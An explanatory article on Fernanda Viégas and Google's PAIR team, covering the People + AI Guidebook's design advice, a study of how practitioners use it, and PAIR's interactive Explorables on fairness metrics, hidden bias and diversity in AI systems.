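# Fernanda Viégas and PAIR's People + AI Guidebook and AI Explorables

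## Viégas, PAIR and the case for explaining AI to non-experts

People + AI Research (PAIR) is a team at Google that studies how people work with artificial intelligence and how to build AI systems around their needs. Two of its works are for readers outside the research community. The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) gives design advice to people who build AI products, mainly user-experience designers and product managers. It draws on input from more than a hundred people across Google's product teams, outside industry and academic research. The AI Explorables, a series of interactive web essays that PAIR began in May 2020, are for anyone. Readers drag a slider or edit a small dataset and immediately see how the results change.

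Fernanda Viégas, a graphic designer turned computer scientist, co-founded PAIR in 2017 and co-led it when the People + AI Guidebook and AI Explorables came out. Her colleagues wrote the Explorables, and PAIR published the Guidebook under the team's name. Much of the public case for such works came from Viégas, who drew on her experience in data visualization, the craft of turning data into pictures people can explore.

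### From data visualization to PAIR

Viégas grew up in Rio de Janeiro and studied graphic design and art history at the University of Kansas. She told Reeve, in *Googler Fernanda Viégas Designs Human-Centered AI for Everyone*, that she did not program until the end of her last undergraduate year. She learned to program at the MIT Media Lab, where she earned a doctorate, and then went to IBM. There she met Martin Wattenberg, a mathematician who has worked with her ever since. The two ran an IBM laboratory that created Many Eyes, a public website for visualizing data. In 2010 they left to start their own studio, and Google bought it three months later, according to the MIT Media Lab.

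One of their best-known pieces, the wind map, shows live wind speeds over the United States as moving trails. In Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, Viégas recalled a meteorologist who had looked at such data daily for 25 years but needed the map to understand some differences in wind patterns, and said, "That's what I want to do."

Wattenberg and Viégas announced the team in *PAIR* on July 10, 2017, and divided its research into work for engineers, for professionals such as doctors and farmers, and for everyday users. They asked whether PAIR could "democratize the technology behind AI" and promised educational materials, "such as guidelines for designing AI interfaces", nearly two years before the Guidebook appeared. The two led 12 full-time staff at the start, according to Engadget's *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017).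 A later interview, Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, also names Jess Holbrook, a senior user-experience researcher, as a co-founder.

Viégas set out her reasoning most fully in the introduction to Google PAIR's *People + AI Research 2019 Symposium Reader* (2019). When she entered the field, she wrote, visualization was "a tool largely for the elite in academia and business". By 2019 journalists and artists were using it to tell stories to the public. She wrote that this changed because people had built tools that a much wider community could use and, more importantly in her view, had found ways to let that community shape the technology itself. She believed AI was due for the same transformation.

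The symposium's term for this was participatory machine learning, which means building AI systems with the active involvement of the people they affect, including policymakers and ordinary citizens, as well as engineers. David Weinberger, PAIR's writer-in-residence, gave a practical reason for it in the same reader. He argued that a team that guesses at the interests of absent people is very likely to miss some interests and misjudge the importance of others.

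The comparison with visualization holds better for access than for influence. Someone who learns to make charts can make them without permission, but understanding how a lending system works doesn't let an outsider inspect it, let alone change it, unless the bank agrees. An essay or a design manual can therefore prepare people to take part, but the company that owns the system has to let them. The Guidebook does at least go to people inside such companies, who decide what a product will explain to its users and what users can correct.

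### Why accuracy is not enough

In the 2020 Google interview, Viégas described her job as helping people "have the right level of trust" in machine-learning systems. People can trust a system too much or too little, as when a doctor accepts every automated diagnosis or ignores them all.

She also said that mathematical measures of accuracy, the traditional way to judge such systems, were "not enough" once the systems affected people's lives. Her example was an app that recommends ten well-rated coffee shops nearby. The app would succeed by those measures, but all ten shops might belong to large chains, and the small local cafés would never learn why customers stopped coming.

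A model is a program that has learned from examples, called its training data, to make predictions. A spam filter learns from old messages that people have marked as spam or genuine. If 1,000 new messages arrive, 200 of them spam, the filter might flag 160, of which 120 are spam. Its recall, the share of all spam that it catches, is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, is 120 out of 160, or 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of genuine messages that it wrongly flags, is 40 out of 800, or 5%. Overall, the filter classifies 880 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but a filter that flagged nothing would still classify 800 correctly.

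Accuracy also depends on the labels that people attach to the data, which can be wrong. In a talk at RStudio's 2020 conference for data analysts, Wattenberg and Viégas showed Facets, a PAIR tool that displays a whole dataset on one screen. They had used it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled pictures that researchers worldwide use to test their models. Among the pictures labeled "cat" that their model had confidently classified as something else, they found a frog. The label was wrong, so the model's correct answer had counted as an error. Their motto for engineers was to debug the data before the program.

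### The loan simulation

The Explorables had a forerunner that predates PAIR. In October 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a new test of whether a model discriminates against a group. To accompany the paper, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt built *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive web page about an imaginary bank.

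Each applicant is a dot, placed along a line by a credit score from 0 to 100. Dark dots are people who would repay a loan and light dots are people who would default. The bank sets a threshold, lends to everyone above it and refuses everyone below. The dark and light dots overlap, so every threshold produces mistakes. With a low threshold, the bank lends to many people who will default, and with a high one, it refuses people who would have repaid.

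The reader drags the loan threshold and sees how the bank's profit changes. A repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, so lending breaks even when the applicant's chance of repaying is 70% (0.7 × $300 equals 0.3 × $700). A bank that wanted only to make as many correct decisions as possible would lend to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. The most profitable threshold is stricter than the most accurate one, so choosing between them means choosing whom to refuse, even before considering differences between groups.

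The page then splits the applicants into a blue group and an orange group. The groups are equally likely to repay, but their scores follow different distributions, so the same score means different things in each group. The reader can drag each group's threshold separately or pick one of four lending rules.

| Rule | What the bank holds equal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | Blue applicants need a higher score than orange applicants |
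| Group unaware | The threshold | Orange applicants get fewer loans |
| Demographic parity | The share of each group that gets a loan | Among people who would repay, blue applicants do worse |
| Equal opportunity | The share of people who would repay that gets a loan | Among people who would repay, both groups do equally well, but their thresholds differ |

Many people would call the group unaware rule fair without further thought, since it holds everyone to the same standard. But Viégas noted in the talk that, among people who would repay, it gives loans to 81% of the blue group and only 60% of the orange group. Demographic parity overcorrects, reversing the gap in favor of the orange group. Equal opportunity, the rule Hardt and his co-authors proposed, gives both groups the same recall, to use the term from the spam example.

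Hardt (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, argued against the two more familiar rules. Deleting race or gender from the data does not stop a model from using them, because other details, called proxies, can reveal them. Demographic parity fails where groups differ. Heart failure, for example, is much more common in men, so a good predictor should flag more men. He also thought equal opportunity gave lenders a better incentive, because they would bear the cost of poor predictions and could reduce it by investing in better ones.

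His rule is harder to apply at a real bank than in the simulation. Each dot on the screen shows whether that person would repay, but a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate the quantity it is meant to equalize. Wattenberg and his co-authors called equal opportunity one tool among many and wrote that mathematics alone was unlikely to produce the best solutions.

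Viégas said in the talk that the page "went kind of viral". She had seen people online write that they had always favored demographic parity and now found equal opportunity more interesting, and others realize that they could not have every kind of fairness at once. A criminal justice department in the United States wrote to ask for something similar, so that its staff could see the trade-offs in the systems they used. This is the makers' own recollection, without visitor numbers or the department's name, but it still suggests that the simulation reached people who would not have read the paper, and that some of them had real decisions to make.

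The response persuaded the team to turn the toy into the What-If Tool, free software that lets people ask the same kinds of questions about their own models without writing code. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018) announced it that September, using a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, the model predicted yes with 73% confidence. The tool then found the most similar person for whom the model predicted no, and the two differed only slightly in age and in occupation. The tool also has five buttons that apply different fairness rules. Weinberger's *Playing with AI Fairness* explained these rules through five experts who advise a mortgage lender and fail to agree. Viégas is one of six co-authors of the research paper on the tool, also titled *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019).

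A person needs a model and a dataset to get much from the What-If Tool, and most people have neither. The Explorables returned to using ready-made examples. Pearce (2020) introduced them on May 7, 2020, in *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations*, complaining that researchers explain the failures of AI in "dense papers filled with formulas", while people who have never studied AI still need to ask critical questions about it. His first essay kept the slider from the loan simulation but used a medical test as its example instead of a bank, and he referred readers to the simulation for more.

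### Who wrote what

Adam Pearce, a data visualization engineer, is the only author named on Google PAIR's essay *Measuring Fairness*. He thanked 19 colleagues by name, including Viégas. The other main authors in the Explorables series are Ellen Jiang and Dylan Baker. The credits for eight of the Explorables, on fairness, bias, datasets and privacy, list Viégas among the people thanked but not as an author.

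Credit for the Guidebook is harder to divide among individuals, because PAIR asks readers to cite it under the team's name. In the program for a 2020 workshop, *Designing Human-Centered AI Products* (Dang, Fisher and Polonski, 2020), Di Dang reported having launched the Guidebook, Kristie Fisher called herself one of its authors, and Vyacheslav Polonski reported writing and teaching as a Guidebook Fellow. Google Design described Holbrook as "one of the creators". Many other people must have contributed, since the Guidebook draws on more than a hundred sources of advice.

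It is uncertain whether Viégas drafted any of the Guidebook. She co-wrote a later study of its users, *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023), whose five authors disclosed that two of them had helped to develop the guidelines, but not which two. She did co-lead the team and sign the symposium introduction. She and Wattenberg opened their 2020 talk with photographs of the whole team and said that these people deserved the credit.

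Viégas's time as co-leader ended gradually. On November 2, 2020, according to Harvard SEAS's *Martin Wattenberg*, Harvard announced that it had hired both her and Wattenberg. They planned to step away from PAIR's day-to-day management but keep giving it strategic direction. The announcement set no date for the handover, which most likely happened between then and spring 2022, when Viégas was due to start at Harvard. The 2023 study lists her under both Google Research and Harvard, with a footnote that she did the work "while at Google Research".

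Later biographies indicate that she still works at Google, although that footnote might suggest she had left. Berkman Klein Center's *Fernanda Viégas* and Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas* both describe her as a professor of computer science at Harvard, with a second chair at its Radcliffe Institute, and a Principal Scientist at Google. PAIR is now part of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and Wattenberg is still a part-time member of the team, according to his Berkman Klein Center biography. At Harvard, he and Viégas lead a research group that has built a dashboard showing chatbot users what the chatbot has inferred about them, such as their age, gender and social class.

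## How the People + AI Guidebook works and how designers use it

PAIR published the first edition of the Guidebook on May 8, 2019. Its six chapters follow the course of product development. A team starts with what users need, then collects data, prepares users for the product, explains its results, takes feedback and deals with errors. Each chapter has a worksheet for the team to discuss.

Readers can check only part of the evidence behind the Guidebook's advice. Its chapter *Explainability + Trust* ends with more than thirty academic and industry references and a note that the Guidebook also draws on dozens of Google user studies whose details are proprietary.

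Google PAIR described the Guidebook as "a living document" in 2019 and released a second edition on May 18, 2021. The new edition added design patterns, which are short, reusable pieces of advice with examples of what to do and avoid. According to Google's launch tutorial, *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, readers can pick one of seven questions, such as how to explain an AI system to users, and go straight to the relevant advice. The edition also had case studies by product teams and a workshop kit. Google reported in the tutorial that over a quarter of a million people had used the first edition, but did not explain what counted as use.

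### Planning a running app

Many of the Guidebook's examples use RUN, an imaginary app that recommends running routes. Its users want more variety so they don't get bored and quit. They also want to track their daily runs while they train for a 10-kilometer race, and to meet other runners at their level.

In the first chapter, Google PAIR's *User Needs + Defining Success*, the team first decides whether the product needs AI. PAIR warns that a simple rule often works just as well and is easier to build, explain and fix. AI is probably better for recommending different things to different people or predicting future events. It is probably worse when people value predictability, when they need to see exactly how the software works, or when the harm from a mistake would far outweigh the benefit of a small improvement. By these tests, RUN can track daily runs with an ordinary log, but AI could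 help it find new routes that suit each runner.

Next, the team decides whether to automate a task or to help people do it themselves, which PAIR calls augmentation. PAIR recommends automating work that people find boring or dangerous, or don't know how to do. It recommends augmentation where people enjoy the task, feel responsible for the result, face high stakes or have preferences they can't easily put into words. A runner might let RUN search the map for flat routes but still want to choose the day's run. Even when a team automates a task, PAIR wants users to be able to preview, edit or undo the result in almost every case.

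The team then has to define success. PAIR calls this designing the "reward function", the formula by which a model counts its predictions as right or wrong. (Engineers would more often call it a loss function, and PAIR treats the two terms as synonyms.) RUN's suggestions can turn out in four ways:

| | RUN suggests the route | RUN does not suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| The runner would want it | True positive: the runner goes on a run they like | False negative: the runner misses a run they would have liked |
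| The runner would not want it | False positive: the runner gets an unwanted suggestion | True negative: the runner loses nothing |

PAIR advises against giving the two kinds of error equal weight by default, because they rarely do equal harm. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire is much worse than one that goes off for no reason, whereas a listener can skip a bad song. Deciding how to weight them involves a trade-off between precision and recall. Suppose a runner would enjoy 20 of the 100 routes nearby. If RUN suggests five routes and the runner likes them all, its precision is 100% but its recall is only 25%. If it suggests 40 and these include 18 of the 20 good ones, its recall rises to 90% and its precision falls to 45%. PAIR leaves the team to settle the balance by testing with users.

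A team can also detect bad suggestions more easily than good routes that RUN fails to suggest. Runners reject bad suggestions, and the app can record that, but they can't report a good route they were never shown. A team that tracks only rejected suggestions will therefore tend to make RUN too cautious. Similarly, the imaginary bank in the loan simulation wouldn't learn which of the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

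PAIR also asks teams to imagine what would happen to users and to society if the model achieved its goal perfectly. For example, an app that maximizes the number of shares might bombard people with notifications. To catch problems that nobody foresees, PAIR suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs and responses. If users reject more than 20% of RUN's suggested routes and playlists, the team checks the model. If they open the app often but finish only a quarter of their runs, the team talks to them and reconsiders how often it sends notifications.

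In the second chapter, the team works out what data these predictions require. Google's tutorial does this for an imaginary app that helps users find more films they like. The app could learn from whether they accept a suggestion, finish the film and rate it highly. RUN could similarly learn from the routes that people accept, complete and rate. PAIR also recommends leaving some noise in the training data, such as misspelled movie reviews or blurry photographs, because real users' data will be noisy too.

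The third chapter is about mental models, the ideas that people form of how a product works. PAIR advises teams to emphasize what the product does for the user rather than the technology behind it, and to prepare users for a product that changes as it learns. RUN has no information about a new user's tastes, so it could begin with a few routes from the local parks department's website. A note could explain that its suggestions will become more personal as the runner completes and rates routes.

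### Calibrated trust

The fourth chapter develops Viégas's idea of "the right level of trust", or calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and checking it when it may be wrong. Google PAIR accepts that a warning may make people trust a given prediction less, but expects them to rely on the product more in the long run because it disappoints them less often.

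In one pair of examples, RUN previews a route after dark. PAIR recommends warning the runner that "our run route recommendations don't include street light data" and advises against "Be careful on your evening run." Both messages urge caution, but only the first tells the runner what the app left out when it chose the route, so they can look for a lit street.

How much to explain depends on the stakes. RUN should tell someone recovering from an injury that the route is flat and even and the pace is slow, not just that it has adjusted the route to help their recovery. On an ordinary day, the same detail might be a distraction.

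PAIR is cautious about showing how confident a model is. A team can show a percentage, sort results into groups such as "best match" and "good match", list the most likely alternatives or draw a range on a chart. Percentages look the most exact, but people may not know what to do differently at 85.8% than at 87%. PAIR's other imaginary app, which identifies plants, might label a photograph "Poison oak (80%)". The figure helps only if about four in five such identifications are correct, and even then a hiker may not know whether 80% is high. A list of the three most likely plants at least gives the hiker a reason to look again.

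PAIR often recommends a partial explanation, because even a model's developers may not know exactly how it reached a result. PAIR also considers it wise to keep proprietary techniques secret, though it would expect full disclosure of software that a government uses to sentence criminals.

In her interview with Google, Viégas gave Google Flights as an example of the Guidebook in use. The service used to alert people to the right time to buy a ticket, but they wondered why they should believe it. The designers used the Guidebook to make the case to their engineers for adding explanations. Together they redesigned the feature to show how the fare had changed over the past few months, and to notify people when it might rise or was unlikely to fall further. Travelers who see the price history can judge for themselves whether today's fare is low. Viégas said that people "responded very well", but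 she gave no measurements. Showing that travelers' trust had become better calibrated, and not just greater, would require figures on how often they followed good and bad advice before and after the change.

### Feedback and failure

The fifth chapter distinguishes explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-down, from implicit feedback, such as ignoring a route. Implicit feedback is plentiful but ambiguous, since a runner may skip a route because of rain. When people give explicit feedback, PAIR wants the product to tell them how and when that feedback will change their experience. PAIR also advises teams to increase automation gradually. If a runner has met a goal of 20 minutes a day on easy routes for several months, RUN can ask whether they would like harder ones.

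The last chapter is about errors, including some that happen when the software works as intended. RUN might suggest a route in a city that the runner visited on vacation last week, but even a good route there is useless once the runner is home. PAIR proposes telling the runner that RUN has removed that city's routes from the list, and letting people teach the app what they expected. If an error could do serious harm, the product should hand control back to the user.

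### What practitioners told the researchers

The fullest evidence on how people use the Guidebook comes from Yildirim and colleagues, who interviewed 31 practitioners from 23 product teams at 14 organizations (nine large companies, four startups and a nonprofit). Sixteen worked at Google. Most were designers, user-experience researchers or product managers, and their products ranged from fraud detection to medical diagnosis. The researchers asked them, in interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, to describe a recent project in which they had used the Guidebook.

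Participants often described using the Guidebook to change how their colleagues thought about AI, though the researchers had expected to hear mainly about design decisions. Seven participants with no earlier experience of AI had used it to teach themselves. Six had given talks based on it, one of them to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and three had used its chapters to structure an internal course. Its examples may also have spread to commercial training. Uxcel's *Understanding error types through outcomes*, a lesson for designers, explains false positives and false negatives with a hypothetical running app, also called RUN.

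The Guidebook gave teams a common vocabulary. One designer considered this among its biggest benefits because colleagues had been using the same words for different things. It also helped designers win arguments. A product manager said that without principles to refer to, any decision about a feature could come down to personal preference. All four user-experience researchers in the study cited the Guidebook much as they would cite published research. When data scientists doubted that one researcher's findings from a few interviews would apply more widely, the researcher found it useful to cite the Guidebook as well. These accounts lend some support to the Google Flights story, in which designers also used the Guidebook to persuade engineers. But an argument can persuade people because it comes from Google, and these engineers, like other readers, could not inspect the company's unpublished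 studies.

People also used the Guidebook for design itself. A designer on a medical diagnosis team asked colleagues to fill in a worksheet separately, naming the intended user, the purpose and the benefit. Their answers differed, so they had to discuss what they were building. On another team, data scientists were trying to predict when all of a search's results had loaded, but user research then showed that people cared only about the first three. The product manager who told this story now used the Guidebook to check that a project solved a real problem.

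Eleven of the 23 teams had made their own guidelines and used the Guidebook as a benchmark for them. They wanted examples from their own field, sometimes a very narrow one. A designer in medicine asked for examples from medical imaging, and another designer said a voice assistant should confirm what it heard, while a chatbot should offer several options. Many teams kept the Guidebook's format of paired good and bad examples and replaced the content.

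Participants referred most to the chapter on explainability and trust, but they used "trust" to describe different problems. Some users did not understand what a product could do, others understood but doubted that it worked, and a few had seen it give biased or wrong results. An explanation may help with the first two problems, but a biased model has to be fixed.

Participants referred least to the chapter on data, mostly because they worked with models that someone else had trained. Of the 20 participants who were not in lead roles, only three had helped collect the original training data. But a team that uses a model trained by others also inherits any problems in its data. According to Yildirim and colleagues, participants who had helped choose data seemed more aware of possible bias. PAIR refers readers to the data chapter for more on bias, so many of the people who most needed that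 advice probably missed it.

The main complaint was that the Guidebook helps teams improve a product they have already chosen but does little to help them choose one. The first chapter covers user needs, but product managers said they needed help even earlier because they did not know which problems a model could solve. Some teams had filled this gap themselves. One listed what AI could do for its customers under four headings (discovery, recommendation, prediction and automation) before holding a workshop on new ideas. Another participant said projects often arrived with machine learning already "pre-baked", which left no chance to ask whether it was needed. Better guidance wouldn't change that unless managers involved designers sooner.

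Participants also found too many consumer examples and too few real ones. Seven said they had difficulty reducing bias, and Yildirim and colleagues judged that industry guidelines, including the Guidebook, treat fairness too generally. PAIR itself says the Guidebook is not an exhaustive resource on fairness. Many participants believed the Guidebook had improved their products, but several did not know how to measure the effect. This made it harder to argue for the extra work when a team was deciding what to include in a first release.

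The study is better evidence of how people use the Guidebook than of how well it works. The researchers recruited only people who had already used it, some through personal contacts, and all the participants said they had come to promote it to others. Designers who read a chapter and gave up would not appear. The researchers were also unable to recruit any engineers or data scientists, so the reports of persuading them come only from the people who did the persuading. Google funded the work, all five authors did it while at the company, and its legal department helped review and approve the paper. All of this would tend to make the findings too favorable, so the criticisms deserve more weight than the praise. The two authors who had helped develop such guidelines did not conduct the interviews, and the researchers noticed no difference between participants inside and outside Google.

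### Other guidelines and generative AI

Microsoft published its Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction in 2019, and Apple and IBM have similar advice, much of which overlaps. Microsoft tells designers to make clear why a system did what it did, and Apple tells them to give people easy ways to make corrections. Yildirim and colleagues, citing a comparison of industry guidelines by Wright and colleagues (2020), noted that the Guidebook covers more ground than the others. It also teaches basic concepts such as the trade-off between precision and recall, which probably explains why so many people used it as a textbook. A short list of rules is easier to check a finished design against, but it is written for readers who already know why models make mistakes.

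All of these guidelines predate the spread of chatbots. Google for Developers' *Best practices for designing generative AI products* (2024) records a talk that Mahima Pushkarna, who co-wrote the interview study, and Sally Limb gave at Google's annual developer conference in May 2024. The conference listing, Google's *People-centered AI*, advertised advice on generative AI from the "recently updated" Guidebook. Yet Google PAIR's front page for the Guidebook still gives May 18, 2021, as the date of its last update and does not mention generative AI. The team may have revised parts of the Guidebook without announcing a third edition.

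Some of the older advice applies to chatbots better than the rest. RUN picks from a set of routes, so each suggestion is either welcome or not. A chatbot's answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so it is hard to place in a table of four outcomes, and a single confidence score for the whole answer would not show which sentence to check. The advice on when to automate, what limits to disclose and how to recover from errors depends much less on the type of model. Calibrated trust may even be harder to achieve with a chatbot, since its wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones.

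The interview study provides little evidence of how designers of such products would fare. Two of its 23 teams worked on code completion, two on text prediction and one on conversational AI, and the researchers did not report their experiences separately. Other designers have begun to write new guidance for generative AI. *Designing AI to Think with Us, Not for Us* (Hutka, 2024) proposes a framework and toolkit meant to help designers rethink both the problem and its solution. The Guidebook's users had said they lacked similar help.

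## The Explorables on fairness and bias

The Guidebook discusses fairness only in general terms, but PAIR devoted its first two Explorables, *Measuring Fairness* and *Hidden Bias* (May 2020), to the subject. Pearce saw such essays for newcomers as part of PAIR's effort to make machine learning "more participatory", and he promised others on feedback loops, privacy and why a system makes a given decision. *Measuring Diversity* followed in March 2021 and *What Have Language Models Learned?* in July. Readers need no mathematics to follow any of them, though the essays are based on a good deal of it.

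### A test that cannot be fair in every way

*Measuring Fairness* lets the reader tune an imaginary medical test with a slider. An aggressive test catches nearly every sick person but also flags many well people. Google PAIR considers this reasonable if a simple follow-up test can clear the well people. If the treatment uses a scarce drug, it may matter more that people who test positive are really sick. In the terms used for the spam filter, the first case favors recall and the second favors precision.

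A problem appears when the reader compares children with adults, because the disease is more common in children (it has a higher base rate). Suppose 60 of 100 children and 30 of 100 adults are sick, and the test has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Among children, it correctly flags 54 who are sick and wrongly flags 8 who are well, so 54 of its 62 positive results are correct (87%). Among adults, it correctly flags 27 and wrongly flags 14, so only 27 of 41 are correct (66%). A positive result is less likely to be correct for an adult because there are more well adults to flag by mistake.

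The reader can try to fix this with a stricter threshold for adults. If the test then catches 20 sick adults and wrongly flags 3 well ones, its precision returns to 87%, but its recall falls to 67% because it misses 10 sick adults instead of 3.

PAIR slightly overstates the case in calling this conflict inevitable whenever the base rates differ and the test is imperfect, as a footnote to the essay explains. The slider changes both kinds of error together, because the model ranks people by how likely they are to be sick and flags everyone above the threshold. A designer who could set the two errors separately could match both recall and precision by catching 27 sick adults and wrongly flagging only 4 well ones, but the false positive rates would then differ.

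| | Children | Adults, same error rates | Adults, stricter threshold | Adults, errors set freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people who test positive | 54 of 60 | 27 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Well people who test positive | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 | 3 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 67% | 90% |
| Precision | 87% | 66% | 87% | 87% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 4.3% | 5.7% |

PAIR leaves readers to work out for themselves why all three measures cannot agree. The answer is in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which links them in one equation, where p is the base rate:

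false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

The equation comes from counting the false positives in two ways. In a group of N people, (1 − p) × N are well, and multiplying this by the false positive rate gives the number of false positives. There are also recall × p × N true positives, and for each one there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives (8 for every 54, in the children's case). Setting the two counts equal and dividing by (1 − p) × N gives the equation. If precision and recall are the same in both groups, only p / (1 − p) can differ. It is 60/40 for children and 30/70 for adults, so the false positive rate must be 3.5 times as high for children as for adults.

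Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The tool's maker replied, also correctly, that the label was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, which came from a county in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova's equation shows that with these rates, a tool with equal precision and equal recall for both groups would still have labeled black defendants who did not reoffend high-risk at about 1.6 times the rate for white ones. COMPAS also identified a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap.

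Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for tests that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. Of the people in each group who get a score of 70%, 70% should be sick, and likewise for every other score. Sick people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should well people. The first condition makes the average score in each group equal its base rate. If sick people average *a* and well people average *b*, then 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* = 0.6 for the children and 0.3*a* + 0.7*b* = 0.3 for the adults. The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is a perfect test. The theorem applies to a doctor's estimates as well as a computer's.

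Unless prediction is perfect, the fairness measures can agree only when the base rates are equal, and sometimes an institution can change those rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, modeled people who adjust their behavior to the consequences of classification, such as fines. An authority could then set the fines so that both groups obeyed a rule equally often, and the measures would agree. But this might require fining one group more than the other after the same classification. It also wouldn't help with the medical test, since people don't choose whether to be sick.

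### Whether the measures capture fairness

PAIR says in another footnote that the essay uses "very academic, mathematical standards for fairness" and that these leave a gap between the algorithm and its social context. Green (2021) builds on that gap in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, arguing that the dilemma comes from studying a single decision in isolation and that reformers should reduce the inequalities before the decision and the harm it causes. For the medical test, this could mean finding out why more children are sick and giving everyone who tests positive a second test before treatment. The equation would still hold, but its consequences would be less serious.

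The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He argues that a perfectly fair prediction can violate nearly all of these measures, even when the base rates are equal. He imagines giving each person a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then sending people to two rooms. In the first room, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In the second, the chances are 60% and 40%. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It treats everyone alike and could not do better, yet it wrongly predicts heads for 10% of the people who get tails in the first room and 40% in the second. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates don't make a prediction unfair, though they may be evidence that something is unfair. The only measure he thinks a fair prediction must satisfy is calibration,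 which requires that in every group, 70% of the people given a score of 70% have the predicted outcome.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that each coin's label describes only that coin, whereas a person's medical or criminal risk score depends on what happened to other people. They compare a car insurer that sets a driver's price from the driver's own record with one that uses the records of people of the same age and gender. They argue that the second practice needs a justification because people have some claim to be treated as individuals, and that one condition for justifying it might be that its mistakes do not fall disproportionately on one group.

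This reply shows that Hedden's coin example doesn't settle the question for real tests, but it doesn't establish that fairness requires equal error rates, and Viganò and colleagues don't commit to any one measure. The two views differ little in practice for a reader of the Explorable, because on either one, a gap between children and adults is a good reason to investigate the test but doesn't by itself prove that the test is unfair.

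### When hiding information makes things worse

*Measuring Fairness* assumes that someone knows who is really sick. In Google PAIR's *Hidden Bias*, the records themselves can be biased. The reader plays a college admissions officer who predicts applicants' college grades, using simulated data. College grades are usually lower than high school grades, and a model trained on earlier students learns to predict the drop without any information about why it happens.

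The model picks up discrimination in the same way. If a sexist culture at the college led to lower grades for women, the model learns to predict lower grades for women and keeps doing so after the culture improves. Removing gender from the data may not prevent this, because of the proxies Hardt had warned about. Membership of a girls' soccer team, for instance, would reveal a student's gender.

PAIR adds a case in which giving the model more information makes it fairer. An alumni interviewer scores applicants accurately, except for favoring the rich. If rich applicants get an extra 0.4 grade points, and half of the applicants with a score of 3.4 are rich, the rich ones will average 3.0 in college and the others 3.4. A model given only the interview score predicts 3.2 for everyone, which is too high for the rich and too low for the rest. A model that is also given each applicant's household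 income correctly predicts 3.0 for the rich and 3.4 for the rest.

This works because the college's own grades, which the model learns to predict, are fair. If professors also gave rich students an undeserved 0.4, the model would predict 3.4 for both groups, and its predictions would match the records perfectly, so no accuracy check would reveal the problem. A team therefore has to find out how people produced the records before it decides what to hide. The same doubt applies to COMPAS, whose developers counted new arrests as reoffending. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the difference in base rates partly reflects policing.

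Income is also a convenient example because an American college that gave its model race or gender for the same purpose might conflict with the law on disparate treatment. Green writes that this law is meant to prevent different treatment based on such attributes.

### Choosing a mix of results

A search engine returns a set of results, so its designers have to ask whether the set as a whole is fair. Google PAIR's *Measuring Diversity* gives the example of a search for "CEO pictures" that returns a page of white men, which may leave other people feeling that they could never be CEOs. It then keeps the mathematics simple by using colored shapes, from which the reader tries to pick a set that is about 30% green and 35% dotted.

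Often no set meets every target, so the reader needs a rule for comparing sets that miss. Suppose the targets are 30% green and 35% dotted. A set that is 30% green and 25% dotted misses them by 0 and 10 percentage points, while a set that is 24% green and 29% dotted misses both by 6. The first set has the smaller mean difference (5 against 6), but the second has the smaller maximum difference (6 against 10). PAIR suggests using the maximum for choices such as a panel of speakers, where it may be more important to avoid representing any one category badly.

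Neither rule specifies which characteristics to count. PAIR shows two groups of doctors with identical scores, one varied mainly in shirt color and the other in gender, and says that gender matters more in most applications. The results also depend on the target a designer chooses. If the target is the current share of women among CEOs, the search results will reproduce the imbalance that made them a problem.

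The essay draws on *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020), which distinguishes diversity, or who appears in a set, from inclusion, or how well the set represents the person looking at it. A page of construction worker images can include many women and still fail on inclusion if the men are doing modern construction work while the women appear as toys, clip art or historical nostalgia.

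In a worked example, Mitchell and colleagues choose two of three pictures of female scientists for a 70-year-old woman with very dark skin. All three pictures match her gender, but the scientists are 31, 23 and 47 years old, with progressively lighter skin. Averaging the scores for gender, skin and age selects the first and third pictures. Judging each pair by its worst score selects the first and second, because the third scientist's skin is the poorest match of all.

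They also tested whether other people distinguished diversity from inclusion by asking online workers to compare sets of stock photographs for eight occupations. The 491 valid responses only partly supported the distinction. Sets designed to be both diverse and inclusive won the most comparisons on both qualities. But people rated the sets designed to be diverse without being inclusive as more inclusive than diverse. This result came mainly from men, while women tended to rate those sets about equally on both. If men and women see the same pictures differently, a team that scores its own search results may miss what other people would notice.

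### What BERT learned about men and women

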